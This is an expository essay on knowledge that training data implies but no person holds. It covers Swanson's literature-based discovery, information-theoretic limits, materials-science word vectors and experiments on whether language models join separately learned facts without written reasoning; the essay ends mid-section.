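# Knowledge that training data implies but no human holds, and whether AI models can infer it

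## What data states, what it implies, and what anybody knows

A body of text or measurements usually implies more than it states. A railway timetable doesn't state the longest gap between trains at a given station, but anyone can work it out from the times listed. Some implications of a large collection of data have never occurred to anybody, because no one person has read all the documents they depend on or because working them out takes too long. Large language models and other AI systems train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Whether they infer what the data leaves unstated matters for science, where a treatment may already follow from published papers. It also matters for AI safety, because deleting a dangerous fact from the training data achieves little if a model can infer it from what remains.

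Announcements that an AI system has "discovered" something tend to conflate whether the answer was already stated in the data with whether anyone already knew it. Either can be true without the other, and most experiments address only one of them.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that the network comes to detect patterns no programmer wrote in. The model's task is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability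 of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three bits.

The prompt is the text a user gives to a trained model. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next-token prediction, with no written steps in between. A model writes a paragraph by making one pass per token and adding each new token to its input. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Fine-tuning means training a trained model further on a smaller dataset. Experimenters often use it to teach a model invented facts that cannot have been in its earlier training data. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the numbers the network computes internally.

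Next-token prediction can reward inference, even though inference isn't an explicit part of the task. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) borrows an illustration from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Near the end of a murder mystery the text reveals the criminal's name, and a model that can predict the name must have inferred it from the evidence. If there are ten suspects and a model knows only the cast list, it gives the right name a probability of one in ten, for a loss of 3.3 bits. A model that tracks the alibis well enough to put 90% on the culprit has a loss of 0.15 bits. Training favours weights that produce the lower loss. Predicting a text can take more inference than writing it did, because the novelist may have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards.

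The incentive is real but easy to overestimate, because one name is a tiny share of a novel's tokens. A model can also reduce its loss by memorising a plot summary or learning which sort of character usually turns out to be guilty.

Finzi and colleagues did find the effect in a controlled setting. They generated sequences from an alphabet of eight symbols, using a table that gave the probability of each symbol based only on the one before it. The model received the table with some entries missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols drawn using the complete table. The program that made the data only looked up probabilities, but the model also had to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. Its final loss matched the theoretical best for a predictor that does both, so the model had acquired a method of inference that was not in the program that generated its training data. These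 are toy sequences, though, and ordinary text offers many more shortcuts.

### Stated, implied and held knowledge

Stated knowledge is a fact that appears outright in some document in the training data. Implied knowledge is a fact that appears in no document but that the data as a whole proves or makes probable. Held knowledge is a fact that at least one person knows, whether or not anyone has written it down. A stated fact may be held or not, and so may an implied one, because holding depends on people rather than on the documents.

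| | Somebody holds it | Nobody holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Paris is the capital of France | One reading in the log of an automatic weather station that nobody has ever looked at |
| Implied | The name of a city that the documents describe only by its distances from other cities, when the experimenters have hidden the name | That fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's disease, before Don Swanson joined two medical literatures in 1986 |
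| Neither stated nor implied | A password that its owner memorised and never wrote down | How many leaves fell from a particular oak in the autumn of 1850 |

A corpus of three documents is enough to show how a fact can be implied and held by nobody:

- A harbour log lists the *Marta* as the only ship to dock at Port Ellery on 3 May.
- A diary mentions that Dr Falk came ashore at Port Ellery on 3 May from a ship that had docked that morning.
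- A shipping register notes that everyone aboard the *Marta* on that voyage had boarded at Lisbon.

Together, the three documents imply that Dr Falk boarded at Lisbon, but no two of them are enough to show it. Without the log, Falk might have come on another ship. Without the register, the *Marta* might have come from anywhere. Only the diary mentions Falk. If three people each read a different document, none of them knows where Falk boarded, though together they have all the information they need to work it out.

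The term for this in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, is distributed knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) defines it as what a group would know if its members shared everything each of them knows. The formal version uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might be. A person knows a claim if it is true in every world that their information leaves open. W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the sets of worlds that the three readers cannot rule out. The group can rule out any world that one reader can, which leaves the overlap, W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ W₃. Falk boarded at Lisbon in every world in that overlap.

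This implication is deductive, meaning that if the documents are true, the conclusion must be true. If the log instead showed that the *Marta* brought in nine of the ten people who landed that day, and we knew nothing else, the chance that Falk was aboard would be 90%, and the conclusion about Lisbon would be probable. That implication would be inductive, like most of what scientific data implies. A wrong deductive conclusion means that a document was false or the reasoning was bad, whereas a sound inductive inference from true documents will sometimes be wrong. Distributed knowledge in the logician's sense covers only deductive implications, because it includes only what is true in every remaining world.

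### Why nobody knows everything that follows

On the possible-worlds account, a person knows everything that follows logically from what they know, because any such claim is true in every world their information leaves open. Anyone who had the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded the possible-worlds approach, noted early in the book that a person may know one thing and fail to see that it entails another, particularly when both are complicated.

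In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson attributes the gap between what people know and what their knowledge implies to the difficulty of computation. A person can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, or the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. He borrows a smaller example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance as 40² − 3², but most of them are stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, though the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowing an answer often means having a fast method for questions of that type, and people have one for multiplying but not for factoring. He doesn't think this solves the problem of logical omniscience in general, partly because a single question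 belongs to many types: asking whether 432,150 is prime looks hard as a question about large numbers, but is easy as a question about numbers ending in zero.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, compares four ways to repair the formalism itself. One of them, awareness logic, keeps the unrealistic notion under the name "implicit knowledge" and adds a narrower "explicit knowledge" for what the person is also aware of. Logical omniscience describes documents better than it describes people, because a corpus implies every logical consequence of its contents, however long the derivation, and no reader knows more than a few of them.

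*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses "implicit knowledge" to mean whatever an algorithm can extract from a model's probabilities, including things the model won't produce when asked. Implied knowledge, as the table uses the term, is instead a property of the data and would exist even if nobody had ever trained a model.

Alan Turing (1950) addressed the same gap in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, when he answered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new, or at least can never surprise anyone. He argued that people believe machines cannot surprise us because they assume that all the consequences of a fact spring to mind together with the fact. They then suppose, he wrote, that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

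Knowledge that nobody held before is not always valuable, though. The blogger Andy Masley asked the AI model Claude how many pieces of avocado toast, at Washington restaurant prices, would cost as much as renovating the city's Union Station. Claude answered roughly half a billion. Masley now had a justified true belief that, as far as he could tell, nobody had held before, but he points out that he could also have reached it with two web searches and a division. If that counts as new knowledge, then AI can create new knowledge, and so can a search engine.

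In the toast example, choosing which facts to combine was easy because the question named both. Swanson's fish oil link also needed little more than two bodies of findings that shared an intermediate topic, but nobody had told him which two. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of them imply nothing that anyone would want to know. Finding a useful new fact usually requires searching through combinations like these and then checking that the conclusion holds up. Masley thinks the sceptics are really thinking of new concepts. He finds it hard to imagine a model arriving at negative numbers if its training data had never hinted that they exist. That doubt is more serious, and it concerns what the data doesn't imply rather than what people have failed to notice in it.

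### Whether processing can add information to data

A theorem of information theory looks at first like proof that none of this can work. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that people have collected about it, and Y anything computed from X. The data processing inequality is then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Sharpening a blurred photograph cannot put back a number plate that the camera never caught. A trained model is something computed from its training data, so its weights cannot carry more information about the world than the data did. Anyone who thinks that language models only recombine what went into them can claim a theorem in support.

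The theorem is correct, but it limits a model to the information in its data, and in Shannon's sense that includes everything the data implies. Dr Falk's port of departure is already "in" the three documents, so a model that works it out stays within the limit, whether or not any reader has ever drawn the same conclusion.

The mismatch is plainer in mathematics. Claude Shannon's measure of information, on which the inequality rests, applies to uncertain quantities. A theorem is not uncertain in that sense, so a proof adds zero bits. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. Because the rules and the training algorithm are both short, AlphaZero learned next to nothing by Shannon's measure or by Kolmogorov's, which is the length of the shortest program that produces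 an object. The researchers conclude that people mean neither quantity when they credit AlphaZero with new insights into chess.

Both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and dropping that assumption changes the result. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider intercepted messages in a cipher whose public key everybody knows. With infinite computation the plain text follows from the cipher text, so the two carry exactly the same Shannon information about the enemy's plans. For any actual reader the cipher text is close to worthless. Their replacement measure fixes a family V of predictors that the observer is able to run:

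I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Here Y is what the observer wants to predict, and each H_V is the lowest average loss any predictor in V can reach, without X or with it. Decrypting the messages raises I_V from about zero to substantially above zero. This computation creates usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for I_V.

Epiplexity, the quantity that Finzi and colleagues introduce, goes further and separates structure from noise. Take all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. Pick the one that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help:

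P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The length of P* is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The remaining term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer. A long run of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either.

Their demonstration uses cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row that results after 48 steps from a random starting row, using three rules that are about equally short to write down. Under rule 15, the models reached near-perfect prediction almost at once because there was little to learn. Under rule 30, the models made no progress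 because the outcome was indistinguishable from noise at any available computing budget. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as training went on and the measured epiplexity was high, so a simple deterministic rule had produced data with a lot for a bounded learner to find.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps, hid some of the starting cells and had models predict the result from the rest. The models reached the best possible loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if they were in effect trying every combination of values for those cells. Data can therefore fully determine a piece of implied knowledge that a learner with limited computation cannot infer.

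*Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, uses the same measure as Xu and colleagues but does not describe this as creating information. It holds that transforming the input only makes existing information more usable, which does not conflict with the inequality. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery* (2026), a paper about physics, similarly describes a simulation as turning implicit structure into an accessible form. I_V and mutual information are different quantities, so the disagreement looks mostly verbal. The cautious wording is probably better, because it reminds readers that a limit remains. No amount of processing will supply a fact that the data neither proves nor makes more probable, as with the leaves of 1850. A system that needs such a fact has to get new data, for instance by running an experiment.

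Epiplexity also does not solve the problem of the avocado toasts. It measures how much structure a learner can extract, and Finzi and colleagues state explicitly that it does not measure whether that structure helps with any particular task.

### Where the inference happens

If a model infers an implied fact, it may do so during training, within a single forward pass, or in written reasoning when somebody uses the model. Experimenters have to know which of these they are testing, because the three have different limits.

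Training adjusts a network's weights to predict an enormous number of tokens, and one underlying fact can help predict many of them. A network that has linked an unnamed city to Paris can predict hundreds of the city's distances to other places without storing each one. This kind of inference is a by-product of compression, and it would have happened during training, before anyone typed a question.

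A model can combine facts it learned separately in a single forward pass. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Owain Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably found the year, 1989, and used it to find the laureate, without writing the year down. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many such steps it can take in sequence before producing a token.

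Written reasoning eases that limit. Once the model has written "1989", the year is part of its input, and the next pass can start from there. Developers have relied heavily on this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant recent gains, particularly in mathematics, coding and science, to systems that generate intermediate steps before they answer. This kind of inference is also the easiest to study because researchers can read the steps, though the steps may not fully describe what the network computed.

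Out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion from facts learned in training when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output. It can happen during training or within a forward pass, and it excludes chain of thought. A model that seems to have reasoned this way may instead have memorised the answer. Evans says that researchers often can't be sure, and that they look for questions whose answers are very unlikely to have been memorised. For example, few people would have had reason to write down the pairing of Swift and Cela before it became a test question.

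A further difficulty with nearly all of the evidence is that experimenters need to know the right answer to mark a model's, so they mostly test implied facts that somebody already knows. Such facts are more likely to leak, since they may well be written down somewhere in the training data. The task is also easier than discovery, because whoever sets the question already knows which pieces fit together. Some tests avoid this problem. A laboratory can measure a quantity after a model has predicted it, and a computer can check every step of an AI system's proof of an open mathematical problem without having had the proof beforehand, just as a person can multiply 43 by 37 without being able to factor 1591.

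## Fish oil and Raynaud's disease: a link that two literatures implied

In Raynaud's disease, small blood vessels in the fingers close in the cold and cut off the blood supply. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help. He got the idea from reading two sets of medical papers, without running an experiment. One set covered Raynaud's patients, whose blood tends to be unusually viscous, and the other covered fish oil, which makes blood less viscous.

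*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes how Swanson found the link. He first searched for Raynaud's and found a few reports of raised blood viscosity and of red blood cells that deform less easily than they should. He then searched the literature on those two properties, leaving out titles that mentioned Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil improved both. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles central to the fish oil half of the argument with 34 on the Raynaud's half, and found no citations or other bibliographic clues to the connection between them.

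### Undiscovered public knowledge

Swanson called such a link "undiscovered public knowledge" because every part of it is in print but nobody has put the parts together. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, trace the problem to specialisation. Scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into specialties small enough to keep up with, so the number of specialties grows but the size of each does not. The number of possible connections between them grows much faster, and hardly anybody has the job of reading both literatures in a given pair.

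The argument requires two literatures that are complementary, meaning that together they support a conclusion neither supports alone. They must also be "noninteractive": neither cites the other, and no other paper cites both. If so, perhaps nobody has ever considered them together.

Swanson and Smalheiser follow the philosopher Karl Popper in treating the published record as a kind of knowledge in its own right, which can contain things no individual is aware of. They concede, however, that they can't know whether a link has already occurred to somebody who never published it. Their method can therefore show that publications implied a link and apparently didn't state it, but not that nobody had thought of it.

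### The A-B-C procedure

Swanson and Smalheiser turned the approach into a procedure with software called Arrowsmith. In it, C is the problem, usually a disease; A is a substance or other factor that might affect it; and B is whatever connects them.

1. The user picks C and either proposes an A or chooses one from a list of candidates that the software generates.
2. The user searches the titles in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers that then held 8 million records, once for A and once for C.
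3. Arrowsmith lists every word that occurs in both sets of titles, apart from about 5,000 uninformative words that it ignores.
4. For each remaining word, a possible B, the software displays the matching A titles and C titles so that the user can compare them.
5. The user reads the promising articles and judges whether "A changes B" and "B influences C" add up to an argument.
6. The user checks whether anyone has already published the link from A to C, and whether the two literatures cite each other.

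Open discovery starts from the disease alone, while closed discovery starts with both A and C and looks for what connects them. The software does the counting, but the fifth step takes someone who knows the subject. The result is an inductive hypothesis, unlike the conclusion about Dr Falk, and Swanson and Smalheiser say explicitly that they aren't trying to prove the link from A to C.

### What clinical trials found

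The first trial of fish oil for Raynaud's appeared to succeed. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil and chilled their hands. After six weeks, the median time before blood flow stopped had risen from 31 minutes to 46 in the fish oil group. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was secondary to another illness did not benefit.

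Swanson presented the trial in a 1989 letter as support for his thesis. But the researchers may have reached the idea without his paper. The reason they gave for the trial was that these fatty acids help blood vessels respond when blood flow is cut off.

Later evidence is weaker. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon* (2009) pooled trials by type of treatment, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant difference for any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials in that review were of poor quality, so they do not settle whether fish oil works. The link also attracted little further study. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers that mentioned both fish oil and Raynaud's, and three of those were about text mining.

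In 1988, Swanson proposed his second hypothesis, that magnesium deficiency plays a part in migraine. He found eleven indirect connections between the two. For example, magnesium inhibits spreading depression, a wave of suppressed activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Other researchers had suggested that spreading depression is involved in migraine attacks. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took magnesium.

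Controlled trials of magnesium for migraine have had mixed results. *Dietary Modulation of Migraine*, a 2026 review, lists two from 1996 that disagree. In one, attacks became 41.6% less frequent with magnesium and 15.8% with placebo. In the other, 28.6% of patients responded to magnesium and 29.4% to placebo. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention*, combined 14 trials of various supplements. They estimated that magnesium prevents 0.8 attacks a month, with a confidence interval that includes zero, but found a significant reduction in the severity of attacks. Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium and Migraine*, reviewed the wider evidence and consider magnesium effective. Later evidence has supported the magnesium link better than the fish oil link.

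But someone already knew of the link between magnesium and migraine and had published it. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1973 German paper in which a doctor named Vosgerau reported stopping migraine attacks in ten patients with magnesium injections. An even earlier report, from 1967, was six sentences long and appeared in a book on the pharmacology of magnesium. Other scientists cited Vosgerau's paper twice in fifteen years. After Swanson discussed it and two other early papers in 1988, about 57 articles cited the three papers in ten years, and all but two of those articles also cited Swanson. He had drawn attention to a stated fact that almost everyone had overlooked, and had given eleven reasons to believe it. That may be at least as useful as finding an unstated fact, but it is a different achievement.

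### Why most chains lead nowhere

Swanson's two famous examples make the procedure look more selective than it is. Wren built a network from 12.9 million MEDLINE records, linking two terms whenever they appeared in the same title or abstract. It had 112,805 terms and 10.9 million links, so each term had about 190 direct links on average. If each of those linked terms also has about 190 links, about 36,000 two-step chains start from a single term. Real networks are even less selective, because a few terms are linked to almost everything ("blood" alone appeared in 17.5% of the records). Wren found that a typical term connects indirectly to most of the network.

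The candidate lists include the useful links, but far from the top. When Wren ranked candidates by how many intermediate terms they shared with the disease, magnesium came 166th for migraine and fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's. At an hour per candidate, someone working full-time down the Raynaud's list would take about six months to reach fish oil. A more refined score, which favoured specific associations over common ones, ranked both substances even lower.

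The absence of papers on a pair is also a weak clue. Swanson calculated that the standard medical index contains over 300 million possible disease-substance pairs. In a largely random sample of 846 pairs, he found no articles on 789.

Many of the chains are also invalid. Aspirin lowers body temperature and malaria raises it, but aspirin doesn't cure malaria, because the fever is a result of the infection and not its cause. Statistical associations have the same problem even without any confusion about causes. If A has a correlation of r with B, and B has a correlation of s with C, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in the range

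rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If r and s are both 0.5, which is reasonably strong by medical standards, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A could go with more of C, go with less of C, or be uncorrelated with it. When r and s are equal, the sign of the correlation between A and C is guaranteed only if both are above about 0.71.

Swanson and Smalheiser found such a case themselves. Clinical evidence suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but one of the indirect connections they found suggested that it might worsen patients' cognitive problems. Both paths link the same A (indomethacin) to the same C (Alzheimer's disease), and only data on patients can show which effect is larger.

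Filtering for plausibility creates a different problem, because the safest hypotheses tend to be the dullest, as Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, four practitioners of what is now called literature-based discovery, point out. If the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may help too, but any specialist would have thought of that. The more surprising a hypothesis is, the less likely it is to be true, other things being equal. They estimate that the main research groups in the field had published only about 25 specific hypotheses in three decades.

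### Word vectors and thermoelectric materials

In 2019 a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showed that a program could do without a list of intermediate terms. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained a small neural network on 3.3 million abstracts. The method, Word2vec, is much simpler than a modern language model. It gives each word a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, and adjusts the vectors until each one is good at predicting the words that appear nearby. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

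cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The researchers ranked materials by how close their vectors were to that of the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that convert a temperature difference into electricity. Some high-ranking materials had never appeared in an abstract with that word or any related term. One was CsAgGa₂Se₄, a compound of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium. Its vector was close to those of "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which were close to that of "thermoelectric". This is the A-B-C pattern again, but the program weighs many Bs at once, so nobody has to pick one.

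The group first checked the ranking against physics calculations of power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance, that had not been used in training. Among 7,663 materials that no abstract had mentioned as thermoelectric, the ten highest-ranked had an average calculated power factor 3.6 times the average for the whole set.

Tshitoyan and colleagues backtested the method to see whether it would have anticipated discoveries. They made 18 versions of the corpus, each ending before a cutoff year between 2001 and 2018, and trained new vectors on each. They then took the 50 highest-ranked unstudied materials from each version and looked for them in later abstracts. Within five years, these materials were on average eight times as likely as random unstudied materials to have been studied as thermoelectrics. They were three times as likely as random materials with a band gap, a property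 most thermoelectrics need. This second comparison is fairer, since any chemist would check for a band gap before starting.

The top five materials from the corpus that ended before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which was first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is now one of the best. Two others were reported as promising thermoelectrics years later. Nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019, and both contain toxic or expensive elements.

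A hit in this test means only that a later abstract mentioned the material alongside a thermoelectric keyword, and the material might have performed badly. The method could also score well by predicting which materials researchers were about to try, whether or not they were right to try them. A chemist who worked on related compounds may have suspected for years that CuGaTe₂ was a good thermoelectric, in which case the vectors captured knowledge that somebody already held.

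*Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, 2022) examined how predictions change when a program takes into account where scientists already work. It combined a similarity score like the Berkeley group's with a measure of how far a material was from the experts on a given property, based on a network of authors and topics. A setting ranged from −1, which favoured candidates near the experts, to 1, which avoided them. The more the program avoided them, the fewer of its predictions appeared in later papers, and for most properties those that did appear took longer. Yet the candidates' scores on theoretical models of the property held up until the setting reached about 0.4. A backtest counts a good material that nobody has tried as a failure, so it favours programs that pick what scientists were already likely to study. But the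 theoretical scores are not laboratory measurements, so the neglected candidates are promising at best.

The vectors were also limited to materials that the text mentioned. Physics World's *text mining could help in the rational design of new materials* reported that the group still had to find a way to make predictions about any others.

### Language models and laboratory tests

Language models can try to read the papers and judge whether the chain makes sense, a step Swanson had to leave to a person. In February 2025 Google announced an "AI co-scientist", a set of agents running on its Gemini model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a problem his group had already solved but not yet published. He wanted to know how certain parasitic pieces of DNA spread across many species of bacteria. These pieces build their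 own protein shells but need tails from viruses to get into new cells. The system's top-ranked answer was that they take tails from a variety of viruses, each suited to different hosts. His group had confirmed this in the laboratory.

People already knew the full answer, and although it had not been published in full, much of it was public. In 2023 the group had published a paper reporting that these elements take tails from viruses. The system had to add that the tails come from viruses that infect different species. Penadés has said that the pieces were already published and that the system put them together.

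In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse presented Robin, a system that looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Its developers did not know the answer beforehand. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. People tested the drugs it proposed on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the results and chose the next candidates. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. Scientists had previously connected the enzymes that ripasudil blocks with macular degeneration, so here too the literature already contained most of the links between the drug and the disease. The cell experiments suggest that ripasudil helps cells clear debris, but they don't show that it helps patients. The history of fish oil suggests that even one encouraging clinical trial might not settle whether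 it does.

Both systems searched for papers and reasoned about them in writing. Joining two findings by out-of-context reasoning is a harder task.

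## Facts learned in separate documents: when models fail to join them

Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Neither document says where Russ's spouse was born, but together they prove it. A two-hop question is one whose answer requires joining two facts through a shared item, called the bridge entity (here, Hay). A system that searches for papers can look up both documents, and a model that writes out its reasoning can write down Hay's name before continuing. A model that has to answer immediately from memory must find Hay and then Hay's birthplace within a single forward pass, which models are surprisingly bad at.

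### How many facts a set of single facts implies

To count the two-hop facts, take each possible bridge entity b, multiply the number of facts that lead to it by the number that lead away from it, and add up the results:

number of two-hop facts = Σ in(b) × out(b)

If every entity has d facts leading away from it, N single facts imply N × d two-hop facts, because each single fact can continue in d ways. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained networks on a toy world with two separate halves, each containing 500 entities with ten facts leading away from each entity. The 5,000 single facts in each half imply 50,000 two-hop facts and, by the same arithmetic, 500,000 three-hop facts. The total grows faster if a few entities connect to almost everything, as "blood" does in the medical literature. In the extreme case, half the facts lead to one entity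 and the other half lead away from it, so N facts imply N²/4 two-hop facts, or 6.25 million for N = 5,000.

A model that can't join facts therefore lacks most of what its training data implies, except where a document states the combination. Most of these combinations are uninteresting. But the chains in Swanson's A-B-C procedure have the same structure, although their links are only probable.

### Invented couples and invented birthplaces

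Real facts are a poor test of whether a model can join facts it learned separately. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model may reply "Yoko Ono" without going through John Lennon, because many documents mention Ono and the song together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace, and fine-tuned four models on them, including Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. No document linked Russ to Showing, so a model that learned the two facts separately could beat chance only by going through Hay.

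For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written steps, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, in separate examples, with each fact phrased 30 ways. They learned those facts essentially perfectly. They also did well on two-hop questions about the 243 triplets when they could write out their steps, but all four models scored at chance when they had to answer directly.

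A model could score at chance and still have partly succeeded, for instance if it always ranked the right city second. The researchers checked for this by measuring the loss on the two models that allowed it, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The loss on the right answers was nearly the same as on answers shuffled at random among the questions, so the models did not favour the right city.

One possible cause is that the network stores the two facts in the wrong order. A forward pass runs through the layers once, from bottom to top. If the network stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it has already passed the birthplace by the time it finds Hay. This can't be the whole explanation, because facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50%. The researchers also forced the right order by training the marriages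 into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still failed. They then added a training objective that rewarded the network for representing the bridge entity partway through the question. The network learned to do this for the couples it trained on, but not for new ones.

Putting both facts in the same training document did help. Llama 3 8B then beat chance without written steps, though it may not have joined the facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that a document mentioning Russ and later Showing lets the model learn a direct association between the two. When they put facts about ten other triplets between the marriage and the birthplace, accuracy fell back to chance.

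In their last and most informative experiment, they taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about how fictional people relate to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about properties of those things that the model might know from its original training, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65%, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. That score is low, but no document links Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to Martin Odersky, who created Scala, so the model must have joined the two facts internally. This surprised the researchers, because if facts learned in fine-tuning were unusable for reasoning, one invented fact should have been enough to make the model fail.

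### Newer models and real facts

Larger models have improved considerably at joining facts when both come from their original training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The answer is radon, which few documents would connect with Tesla's age. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

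Gemini's scores came from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Without them, the model scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Google offers no way to turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, and concedes a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

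*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers kept only chains in which the model could answer a separate question about each fact. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models joined two facts from memory 37–64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time. The researchers removed chains whose non-adjacent entities had a direct link in Wikidata, but some document may still mention both ends of a chain, so a few of the successes could be shortcuts. The failures are harder to explain away, because the models had shown they knew every fact they needed.

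### Why a fact can work alone but not as a second step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in a network small enough to analyse in detail. They trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 40,000 single facts about invented entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers, built from only 95% of the single facts. The facts used in these questions are called "practised" here, and the other 5%, which the network saw only as single facts, are called "unpractised".

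They then tested the network on new two-hop questions with every combination of practised and unpractised facts. In their labels, I stands for a practised fact and O for an unpractised one, in the order the question uses them. The last column gives the scores of a redesigned "looped" network.

| Test split | First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | Reaches perfect accuracy | 100% |
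| OI | Unpractised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| IO | Practised | Unpractised | Stays near chance | 97% |
| OO | Unpractised | Unpractised | Stays near chance | 84% |

The standard network could use an unpractised fact as the first step of an inference but not as the last. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues checked which entity its internal state represented at each layer. By layer 5, the network had formed a clear representation of the bridge entity. They confirmed that the network used this representation by replacing it with one of the same entity taken from a different single fact. As training went on, the network gave the right answer after more of these swaps, and its accuracy on the II and OI splits rose alongside, so the first step was working.

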